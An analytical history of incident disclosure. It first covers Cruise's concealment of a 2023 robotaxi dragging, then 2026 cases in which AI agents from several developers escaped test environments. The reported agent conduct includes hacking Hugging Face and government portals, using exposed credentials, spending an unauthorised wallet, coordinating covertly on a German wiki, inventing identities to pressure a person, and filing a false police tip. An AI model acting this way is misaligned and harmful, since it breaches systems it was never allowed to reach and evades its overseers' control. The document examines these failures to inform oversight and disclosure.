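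Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. The team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about it. After the meeting, another lawyer wrote that the video had cut out before the car moved again. He expected questions once NHTSA had the complete file, which Cruise sent at 1:40 that afternoon.

The DMV did not get its copy until 13 October, and the CPUC did not get one until the 19th. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm which video Wood had played to the DMV but thought it was probably the full one. Bleich, who attended that meeting, said he had watched the officials' reactions instead of the screen, so he left still unaware of the dragging. Several employees later recalled hearing that colleagues were relieved the DMV had not noticed it.

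The method worked with city officials, who saw the car move with the woman underneath and asked about it. But nobody at Cruise went back to NHTSA or the DMV that day to explain what the regulators might have missed.

Cruise was still running its fleet, and at 12:40 p.m. engineers and safety staff asked the leadership whether to ground the cars until a fix was ready. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding them, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". A regulator who did not know about the dragging could not challenge this judgment about public safety.

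### Whether Cruise meant to mislead regulators

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day and showed it to city officials. Anyone who hoped to hide the dragging from the DMV would have had to assume that neither NHTSA nor the city would tell the DMV about it. The DMV did learn of the dragging from another agency.

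This is good evidence against a company-wide plan, but it does not explain why people who knew that the connection had failed stayed silent. They also had another chance to tell NHTSA, whose rules required a written report within a day, covering events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging drafted the report and sent it for approval to the two lawyers who had discussed the dragging or the missing footage that morning. Cruise changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" but did not add the dragging. A second report, on 10 October, also left out the dragging and said there were no updates. Cruise corrected the account only in a third report on 3 November, after GM had urged it to.

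In November 2024 Cruise admitted that its first report was false and that it had provided it "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors will not pursue the charge if Cruise meets certain conditions for three years.

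Cruise's formal admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, but at least for the written report, the admission deserves more weight. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise, and it said its conclusion was based on the evidence it had reviewed so far. The admission is still open to doubt because Cruise had a strong incentive to settle, no court tested the evidence, and the announcement does not identify which employee had the intent. Cruise had also sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before it filed the report.

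Dan Luu, who published a condensed version of the Quinn Emanuel report, argues that conduct the report condemns is normal in technology companies, and probably more open than at most large ones. If he is right, that helps explain why so many employees thought it was enough to show a video and wait. But following industry norms is a weak defence for a company testing heavy machinery on public roads. Cruise said in its later settlement with NHTSA that it had amended four reports to add details about its automated system, so incomplete reporting may have been a habit.

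### The penalties and GM's exit

The DMV's suspension began a run of losses that lasted more than a year:

| Date | Consequence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits; Cruise soon paused driverless service everywhere | None |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, and Vogt resigned | None |
| December 2023 | Cruise cut 24% of its workforce; by late January, 11 employees involved in the briefings had left | None |
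| June 2024 | The CPUC approved a settlement over withheld information | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA and Cruise agreed a consent order over incomplete reports | $1,500,000 |
| November 2024 | Cruise reached its agreement with federal prosecutors | $500,000 |
| December 2024 | GM said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business | None |

According to Fortune (2024), Cruise originally offered the CPUC $75,000, while the possible fine was $1.5 million. The NHTSA order also required a plan for better reporting and quarterly meetings, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

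The three penalties Cruise paid came to about $2.1 million. The Verge Today (2024) reports that GM lost $435 million on Cruise in the third quarter of 2024 alone, which works out to about $2.1 million every eleven hours.

The accident and the concealment caused very little of that quarterly loss. GM had already lost more than $700 million on Cruise in the third quarter of 2023, which ended two days before the accident. Cruise was spending heavily on a service that brought in little revenue, and it spent less after it shrank. The more important damage was that Cruise lost more than a year in which it could have expanded.

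The concealment caused only part of that delay. The DMV gave two reasons for suspending the permits: Cruise's cars might not respond safely to accidents involving pedestrians, and Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. The first reason would have applied even if Cruise had told the DMV everything on 3 October. NHTSA's investigation also covered three other incidents involving pedestrians.

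Cruise might still have shortened the stoppage by being candid. By 2 November, it had developed a software change that it said would have kept the car stationary. If it had grounded the fleet on 3 October and explained why, it could have asked to return once regulators had checked the change. Because it withheld information, it also had to persuade regulators to trust its reports, while replacing many of the people who normally dealt with them. As with the companies that hid cyberattacks, outsiders cannot cleanly separate the damage caused by the event from that caused by concealing it.

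All three penalties were for what Cruise reported or withheld, and most of the senior departures followed from the same failures. GM's exit is much harder to attribute to them. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, and it said it was leaving because of the time and money needed to expand and growing competition from other robotaxi companies. Those problems existed before the accident, although the long stoppage made them worse. The concealment probably made GM less willing to continue, but GM might have stopped funding Cruise even if Cruise had been candid.

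## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026: what four developers knew and said

Cruise's senior leaders learned within hours that their car had dragged a pedestrian. In July 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took about a week to learn that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. By then Hugging Face had announced the attack. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that their models had also entered other organisations' systems.

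The break-ins at Hugging Face and several other companies happened while developers were testing how well their models could attack computers. To measure a model's full ability, OpenAI and Anthropic ran it without the safeguards in their public products and relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents away from outside systems. If the isolation failed, the agents could do harm until somebody noticed.

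### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

OpenAI acknowledged in a technical report on 26 August that its staff had seen signs of trouble for about six weeks before the attack. In late May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and recognised that the agents were exchanging messages, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

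The agents' activity then knocked out an internal software service, which set off another alert on 5 July. This time responders found signs that an intruder had taken administrator control of the service. They shut it down, closed the weaknesses they knew about and told the software's developer. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

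OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to the leaders" who handled the 5 July incident. Yet responders had identified the message board eight days earlier. If both statements are right, the information got lost between the on-call staff and their leaders, much as engineers' worries about the space shuttle never reached senior NASA officials. But "not apparent" could describe a leader who never received the June findings, or one who read them and missed their importance.

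Restarting the tests on 7 July is a clearer case of mistaken confidence. The leaders had repaired one service, apparently without realising that agents had been finding ways out of their environment since May. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the cybersecurity consultancy IANS, reaches a similar judgment and adds that questions about governance remain unanswered.

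### From the intrusion to the announcement

The technical report and Hugging Face's public statements establish the main dates:

- 11 to 13 July: OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, saw some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data.
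- 19 July: A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal network. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- 20 July: OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and got in touch again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack and that an OpenAI address had turned up in its own investigation.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible.

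On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data were safe. This is the best evidence that OpenAI did not yet know it was the attacker, because a company that knew would be unlikely to ask its victim that question. Hugging Face could have contradicted this account if it were false.

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity on OpenAI's network. But the sentence directly followed a description of the attack on Hugging Face, so a reader could easily have thought that OpenAI had discovered that attack too. The statement did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on its own servers. It did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, or what the internal team had seen in May.

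Before the technical report appeared, Reuters published a story based on unnamed sources, which The Straits Times ran as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. It reported that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for about a week, and that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI alerted it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

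OpenAI's own dates later confirmed Reuters' central claim but differed on a smaller point. Reuters' sources thought the two companies had first communicated on about 20 July, but OpenAI had made contact as a customer three days earlier. Reuters also wrote of a single agent when hundreds had taken part. OpenAI may have had these details in mind when it objected, but because it named no error, its objection mainly cast doubt on the whole story.

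OpenAI told the public within a day of making the connection, which is faster than almost any other disclosure in this history. But it had little to gain by waiting, because Hugging Face had already found an OpenAI address in its investigation and would probably have named the company itself.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant all the agents to work in isolation.

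The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of their work. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out.

OpenAI's response was outside their remit. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, before anyone at OpenAI had connected its agents with the attack. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out or check its claims. Their work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't show who at OpenAI knew about the earlier warnings.

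A reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets. METR itself has called for broader inquiries into why agents misbehave. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months but suggests that a narrower first one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

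More internal records may become public. Axios reports that in August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other states asked the company to preserve documents.

### The German wiki

The strongest evidence that OpenAI knowingly stayed silent involves DseWiki, a German wiki edited by programmers. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left each other messages there. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, reports that four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, or about 277 edits a day.

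Anyone could have seen these edits. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found them in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. They found them by searching the open web (Stan, 2026, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*).

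Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and had kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) repeated this account. Before Reuters published its story, OpenAI told the news agency that it could not respond meaningfully to findings it had not seen. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

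On 5 September, after the story appeared, OpenAI gave its reasons in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full. It had considered the wiki incident a case of misalignment, the industry's term for a model acting in ways its developer did not intend, "similar to the ones we'd shared". To reach that view, OpenAI must have known about the incident and assessed it, so the statement supports Reuters' account of what officials knew, though OpenAI did not say in it when they found out.

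The timing makes OpenAI's blog post of 26 August look incomplete. The company described "rare cases" in which agents had found ways to communicate during training, and illustrated them with a hypothetical example. It did not disclose the wiki, though officials probably knew about it by then if "weeks" means at least two. The word "rare" may have been accurate, since OpenAI had reviewed millions of runs and 3,103 agents would be about 0.1% of three million. But the wiki's users could not have learned from the post who had been editing their site.

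OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission, which confirmed receiving the report but would not say when. If OpenAI filed it before Reuters published its story, then it had delayed telling the public but had not kept the incident completely secret, since a regulator knew. If it filed afterwards, press coverage had forced that disclosure too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the European code OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event.

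### OpenAI's review of its logs

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for other incidents. On 28 July it announced that its models had used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services during the attack, and for a few more accounts during other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners and had found nothing else as serious as the attack.

The review also found that an agent had entered an Australian health statistics portal in June. Australia's prime minister made this public on 24 September. The next day OpenAI disclosed that agents had also taken public information from the websites of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC credentials, reached non-public SEC information or changed anything there, according to CBS News' *OpenAI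 reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

OpenAI told the agencies before it told the public. Conger, Swanson and Kang report in *OpenAI's systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue* that it had notified them "in recent weeks" and that the agents had used login credentials found online to collect the census data. A Commerce Department spokesperson replied that the data were available to anyone. Both statements can be true, since a website may require a login even for public information.

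Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI was still investigating. The department had found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents and was prioritizing by severity. He admitted to slowness but not to concealment. His statement also implied that OpenAI had found incidents it had not yet announced.

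On 28 September, Transluce reported another possible case, involving crude, apparently failed attempts to hack the Library and Archives Canada website on 28 May and 9 June. The attempts resembled activity Transluce had already traced to OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently attribute them to the company. The Canadian government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

In mid-October, OpenAI added four incidents from June to a public list, bringing the total to 19. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had learned of three of the four only in August or September. It marked two of them as critical. In one of these, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In a third case, which OpenAI discovered in September, a model had spent cryptocurrency from a wallet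 its testers had not given it.

Forlini's account implies that OpenAI knew about the remaining June incident sooner, so slow detection can't explain that whole delay. Most of the 19 incidents dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them. It disclosed an incident from 6 October more quickly, before her article appeared ten days later. OpenAI says it now monitors all its training and evaluation traffic. One quick disclosure is consistent with that, but it can't show how many incidents the new monitoring misses.

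### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began reviewing its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reports that it stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, after finding runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. It notified Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, and the three affected organisations on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July.

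The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had been unaware of them for about three months. Like the cold-store manager with the stuck dial, it had trusted a safeguard that nobody had tested. It believed, and had told its models, that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Anthropic accepts that it might have found the problem by checking the connections beforehand or reading the logs more thoroughly.

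Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and the company had not yet reached the third. It could probably have kept these incidents secret for some time, so its disclosure of them within six days is better evidence of candour than OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face.

Anthropic had something to gain from speaking early, though. It ended its post with a comparison favourable to itself, stressing that its models had not broken out of a sealed environment and that its review had been "proactive". The review was proactive towards the three organisations, but Anthropic acknowledged that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it. By publishing before a reporter found the incidents, Anthropic could also argue that they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models.

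Anthropic's later disclosures took longer. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. On 31 August Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was still analysing the incident. On 23 October it published an internal review of what seems to be the same test. The model had invented identities to pressure a person into approving malicious software, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

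On 9 October Anthropic also disclosed that another Claude model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website 83 days earlier, on 18 July. The site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Anthropic's July review would not have caught the incident, because the review covered only cybersecurity tests and the model had been doing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It is unclear when the company found the incident.

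### Meta and Google

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and hacked another company. Irregular had run this test too, and its spokesperson said it involved the test-environment problem Anthropic had disclosed the previous week. The Associated Press gives no date for the hack or for Meta's discovery of it, so it is unclear how long Meta knew before disclosing it.

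Google's case is more troubling. On 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, it confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, again in tests run by Irregular. Here, too, the Associated Press does not say when Google learned of the hacks, nor does it say whether Google had told the companies.

Google had good reason to check its May tests by 30 July at the latest, when Anthropic published its account of what had gone wrong in Irregular's tests. Irregular had known of the problem since 27 July. Google confirmed its own incidents 50 days after Anthropic's post. If Google checked promptly, it probably knew for weeks and said nothing until a journalist asked. If it did not check, or Irregular did not tell it of the problem, it stayed unaware for longer than necessary. A different fault may also have caused Google's incidents, which would have made them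 harder to find. Only dated records from Google or Irregular could show what happened.

These developers used a contractor, Irregular, which put another company between them and the evidence of what their models had done. Hood's agency strategy has the same effect, but nothing suggests that the developers hired Irregular to avoid blame. Anthropic did not use the contractor as an excuse and wrote that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

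### How long disclosure took and who prompted it

The known dates are uneven, and for some incidents the most important one is missing.

| Event | Discovery by the developer | Private notice | Public disclosure | Who prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face's announcement and an internal alert |
| OpenAI: German wiki, 11 May–2 July | Weeks before early September | European Commission, date not public | 5 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
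| OpenAI: SEC and Census Bureau sites, summer | During the log review | In the weeks before 25 September | 25 September | OpenAI's review; Transluce published related findings that day |
| OpenAI: four incidents in June | Three in August or September | Not known | Mid-October | OpenAI's review |
| Anthropic: three organisations, from April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police site, 18 July | Not known | Not known | 9 October | Not known |
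| Meta: one company, date not known | Not known | Not known | 5 August | Not known |
| Google: three companies, May | Not known | Not known | 18 September | *Wall Street Journal* |

By 30 October, Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, had collected a larger set of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version. Manifold stands to gain business if customers worry about rogue agents, so its choice of incidents deserves some caution.

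The 70 days also combine two delays: the time a developer took to discover its role in an incident and the time it then took to disclose it. Anthropic disclosed an April incident at least 91 days after it happened, but had known about it for only six days. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack ten days after it began, but had known of its own involvement for only one day. In both cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew, and better monitoring could have shortened that part. A rule requiring disclosure within three days of discovery would have made Anthropic's disclosure only three days earlier.

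The median may still be too low, because Manifold can count only public incidents, not those that developers are still hiding or have not found. If ten more incidents from May 2026 became public in December, each would add a delay of about 200 days to its figures.

Outsiders found many of the known incidents. Hugging Face detected its own intruder, two researchers found the wiki edits, Transluce found the attempts on the Education Department and probably OpenAI's agents in Canada, and a British government institute reported one of the Claude incidents. The organisations that the agents entered did not always notice them. The two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, although one of the three incidents had exposed several hundred rows of a company's data.

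The developers found most of the other cases themselves, but mostly in searches they began after July. OpenAI reviewed its logs after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic began its search after OpenAI's announcement. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruder, both companies might have kept believing their test environments were sealed.

### The companies' reasons and the critics' answers

OpenAI's simplest explanation for its slow disclosure is that it had a lot to examine. Four sources told Reuters that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. It makes sense to deal with a break-in before a harmless visit to a public website. But a backlog is a better excuse for missing an incident than for failing to disclose a known one, and a company that can't keep up with its tests could run fewer of them. Marley Smith of the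 World Ethical Data Foundation, a non-profit, asked whether OpenAI had left its agent unattended or had watched it without knowing how to contain it, and considered both possibilities alarming.

OpenAI also argues that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. It had traditionally treated misalignment as a research question and described it in technical publications. It classed the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, so it followed an ordinary security procedure and told the public the next day. How OpenAI classified an incident therefore helped determine whether the public learned of it quickly.

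That choice was open to dispute. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, described the wiki activity as a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed based on its own analysis. The NSA had similarly relied on its own reading of "archived data" when it decided that a court's rule did not cover its alert list. OpenAI was not breaking a court order, and it may have classified the activity correctly, but outsiders could not challenge that classification while they did not know about the incident.

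OpenAI's claim that the wiki resembled cases it had already shared is weaker. A general description of a behaviour may be enough for researchers who want to know what models can do, but the moderator deleting the agents' pages in June needed to know whose agents they were. OpenAI more or less conceded the point on 5 September, when it wrote that its practices had to expand and promised a reporting framework within weeks.

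Some critics doubt that better voluntary practices will be enough. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI agents, told Reuters that there had to be government oversight "because it won't happen otherwise". He argued that companies racing to release the best models may be reluctant to pay for burdensome security. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, thinks 70 days is far too long, though he accepts that a company may need time to fix a weakness before describing it. That is a good reason to withhold technical details for a while, but the developer can usually still privately warn the organisation whose systems its agent has entered.

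### Ignorance or concealment

The record mostly suggests that the developers did not know what their agents were doing at the time. Conger and colleagues write that in every known case the developers learned what their AI had done only afterwards. OpenAI is a partial exception because some of its staff had seen agents misbehaving in May and June, but nothing published so far shows that anyone there knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

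Anthropic told the affected organisations within three days of discovery and the public within six. OpenAI knowingly left the wiki undisclosed for weeks and acknowledged it only after Reuters published the story. That is concealment in the sense used in this history, even if the officials involved sincerely thought the incident unimportant. There is less evidence that they meant to deceive anyone. Reuters' account suggests that executives were preoccupied with a worse problem, and OpenAI denies that its lawyers held back an investigation.

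OpenAI had reasons to stay silent, too. Its executives were preparing for a possible sale of shares to the public, according to Reuters, and news of another incident so soon after the Hugging Face attack would have been unwelcome. But this is evidence only of a motive and doesn't show that OpenAI concealed anything, since honest companies also have investors.

The difference between OpenAI's two main disclosures fits Dye's model well. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack within a day, when the victim already had evidence against it, but kept quiet about the wiki while apparently nobody outside knew. Severity could also explain the difference, because the attack was much more serious and an honest company would have announced it first. In October, OpenAI added critical incidents to its list without any known outside prompting, which could help separate the two explanations. But Transluce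 and several newspapers were by then looking for traces of its agents, so it had more reason to expect exposure.

Anthropic and Meta both made disclosures within about two weeks of OpenAI's. This resembles the clustering of bad news that Acharya and colleagues modelled, and it raises a similar question about whether the two companies had been withholding theirs. Anthropic says it had no bad news to withhold in July and went looking for problems. METR may be able to check this, because Anthropic has discussed giving it all the transcripts for an independent review. The transcripts would show when the models reached outside systems, but METR would also need Anthropic's internal messages to establish when its staff first knew.

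## The Medicare portal breach of 2026: how word reached the company, the government and the public

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The public heard about it 97 days later from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. In the meantime, the news passed from OpenAI's security team to a government inbox, then to the agency's technical staff and the prime minister's office, with a delay at every stage.

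The government's handling of the breach is unusually well documented. On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, arranges the main events in a timeline. The documents can show what information reached the government and when, but they reveal much less about who knew what inside OpenAI.

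Published dates often differ by a day because eastern Australia is 14 hours ahead of New York and 17 ahead of San Francisco. The break-in, for example, happened on 18 June in America and 19 June in eastern Australia. All dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 July, which must be a mistake, since OpenAI and the government's documents both give June.

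### What the agent did on 19 June

OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without the full safeguards of its public products. It asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's later statement, the model was supposed to answer such questions from published statistics.

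The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal agency, and failed. Between about four and five in the morning, it moved on to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a site where researchers look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. When this site also refused some of its requests, the agent found that the server would run commands sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server.

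Neither the government nor OpenAI found any evidence that the agent had reached personal records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the portal held no individual claims, bank details or medical histories, according to LBC's *OpenAI agent hacked into Australian website in first known breach*. The portal was also separate from the main Medicare system. A forensic investigation was still under way when he spoke, but the portal stored only totals, so a breach could expose little about individuals.

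The more serious danger was the vulnerability in the site. Technical staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, confirmed it on 15 September, 88 days after the agent had used it. Anyone else who discovered it in that time could have used it too. OpenAI had known about it for 34 of those days.

### Discovery and delay at OpenAI

OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company found it while searching its old test records after the Hugging Face attack, and there is no sign that anyone there knew earlier. The search was bound to take time because it covered "billions" of runs. But in late May, OpenAI's staff had seen agents using the internet without permission. If they had started monitoring where the agents went, they might have caught the Medicare break-in within days.

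The company then waited another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 30 days for this wait and 84 for the whole period from break-in to notice. The correct total is 83 days; he adds a day by using American dates for the first two events and the Australian date for the last.

OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some of this was necessary, because OpenAI had to establish which site the agent had entered and whether it had seen anything that was not public. Yet after four weeks of checking, OpenAI told Services Australia it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys that open a system). Its public statement 19 days later said the model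 had retrieved credentials, among other things. OpenAI may have learned more by then, or meant something narrower in the first message. Either way, the agency needed to know at once, because replacing stolen credentials is one of the first steps after a break-in.

The company had two possible reasons to stay silent, though no published record shows that either affected when it disclosed the breach. It was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack, and in late August it published a long technical report on that attack without telling the public about the Medicare breach. In September it was asking an Australian parliamentary inquiry to reconsider a ban on training AI models with the country's creative work.

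Strategic silence also explains only part of what OpenAI did. Apparently nobody outside the company knew about the break-in, so under Dye's disclosure model OpenAI could have kept quiet indefinitely, but it chose to tell the agency. That choice looks a little less voluntary because the notice went out within days of OpenAI's statement about the German wiki. OpenAI may have sent the notice sooner because of that embarrassment, or the investigation may have finished that week.

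### Whether Altman knew when he met Marles

Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before the company notified the government. When asked later, Marles said he did not know what Altman personally knew at the time. Stone reports growing anger inside the government and a belief that OpenAI had "managed" people instead of telling them everything.

Whether Altman could have been hiding the break-in depends on the date of the meeting. Before 12 August, even OpenAI's security team may not have identified it, so he could hardly have been hiding it. Between then and 10 September the company knew, but its chief executive might not have, and no public evidence shows that he did. OpenAI sent the notice as a routine message from its security team, which suggests that the matter had not reached top executives. After the attack on Hugging Face, though, Altman had every reason to ask what else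 the search was finding. He certainly knew by the time Albanese telephoned him shortly before the announcement, but any earlier date is a guess without OpenAI's internal messages.

### An email to the inbox for tips

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September. The company had sent it to an address where the public can report security flaws. In the email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", explained that one of its models had found a way to run instructions on the server, and offered to brief the agency and supply evidence.

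There is a case for using that address. Security researchers who find a vulnerability in someone else's website normally write to this kind of inbox, and the people who read it know how to get the problem fixed. But OpenAI's own model had already used the vulnerability to get in and had left a file there, so OpenAI should also have written to somebody senior.

OpenAI knew whom to contact in the Australian government. A senior government figure told Stone, "They know our phone numbers; it's mad that they didn't use them." In December 2025, an OpenAI employee emailed a press release and a draft blog post to a list that included a Treasury address, according to emails that Australia's industry department released under freedom of information law (DISR, 2026). Stone also reports that, according to a commercial directory, OpenAI had about 75 staff in Australia, and that it had retained a firm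 with four registered lobbyists since July.

But the people with those phone numbers worked on policy and publicity, and the email came from the security team. If the two groups did not talk to each other about incidents, the choice of inbox was a case of structural secrecy inside OpenAI. If they did, somebody may have chosen that inbox because it would attract less attention. The wording of the email fits either explanation.

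Staff at Services Australia found OpenAI's email at 2.12pm on Friday, 35 and a half hours after it arrived, during what the agency calls a "daily sweep" of the inbox. Although OpenAI had picked a poor channel, a daily sweep should have caught the email sooner, so on Thursday staff either missed it or didn't look.

### Nine days in Canberra

Services Australia's security staff began triaging the report on Friday afternoon but did not start testing the claim until Monday 14 September. The agency's security operations centre works around the clock, so testing could have started over the weekend. Staff may have given low priority to an unconfirmed tip about a statistics site, which would have been sensible if it had been an ordinary tip.

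That Monday, the agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". Analysts worked on it overnight and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday with help from penetration testers, who try to break into systems to find weaknesses. Services Australia reported the matter that day to the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

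The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach about four days later, around Saturday 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. The government's cyber experts were unaware for less than those nine days, because the Signals Directorate had known since Tuesday. But the delay still mattered, because the coordinator's job is to bring agencies together in an incident, and the AI institute was well placed to see why this one was unusual.

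How people described the problem may be part of the explanation. OpenAI's email and McDonald's message both referred to a vulnerability. Agencies find vulnerabilities all the time, but an AI agent breaking into a government server on its own was new. If later messages also put the flaw first, each reader would have had little reason to alert a minister.

The tabled messages show that, once the news had spread, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. They had reason to worry, because OpenAI had just introduced a framework for disclosing incidents and had published six other cases. An early announcement would have made ministers look uninformed, and it could have drawn attackers to a site whose weaknesses the agency was still repairing. This worry suggests that officials wanted to control the timing of the announcement, but it isn't evidence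 that they hoped to keep the breach secret.

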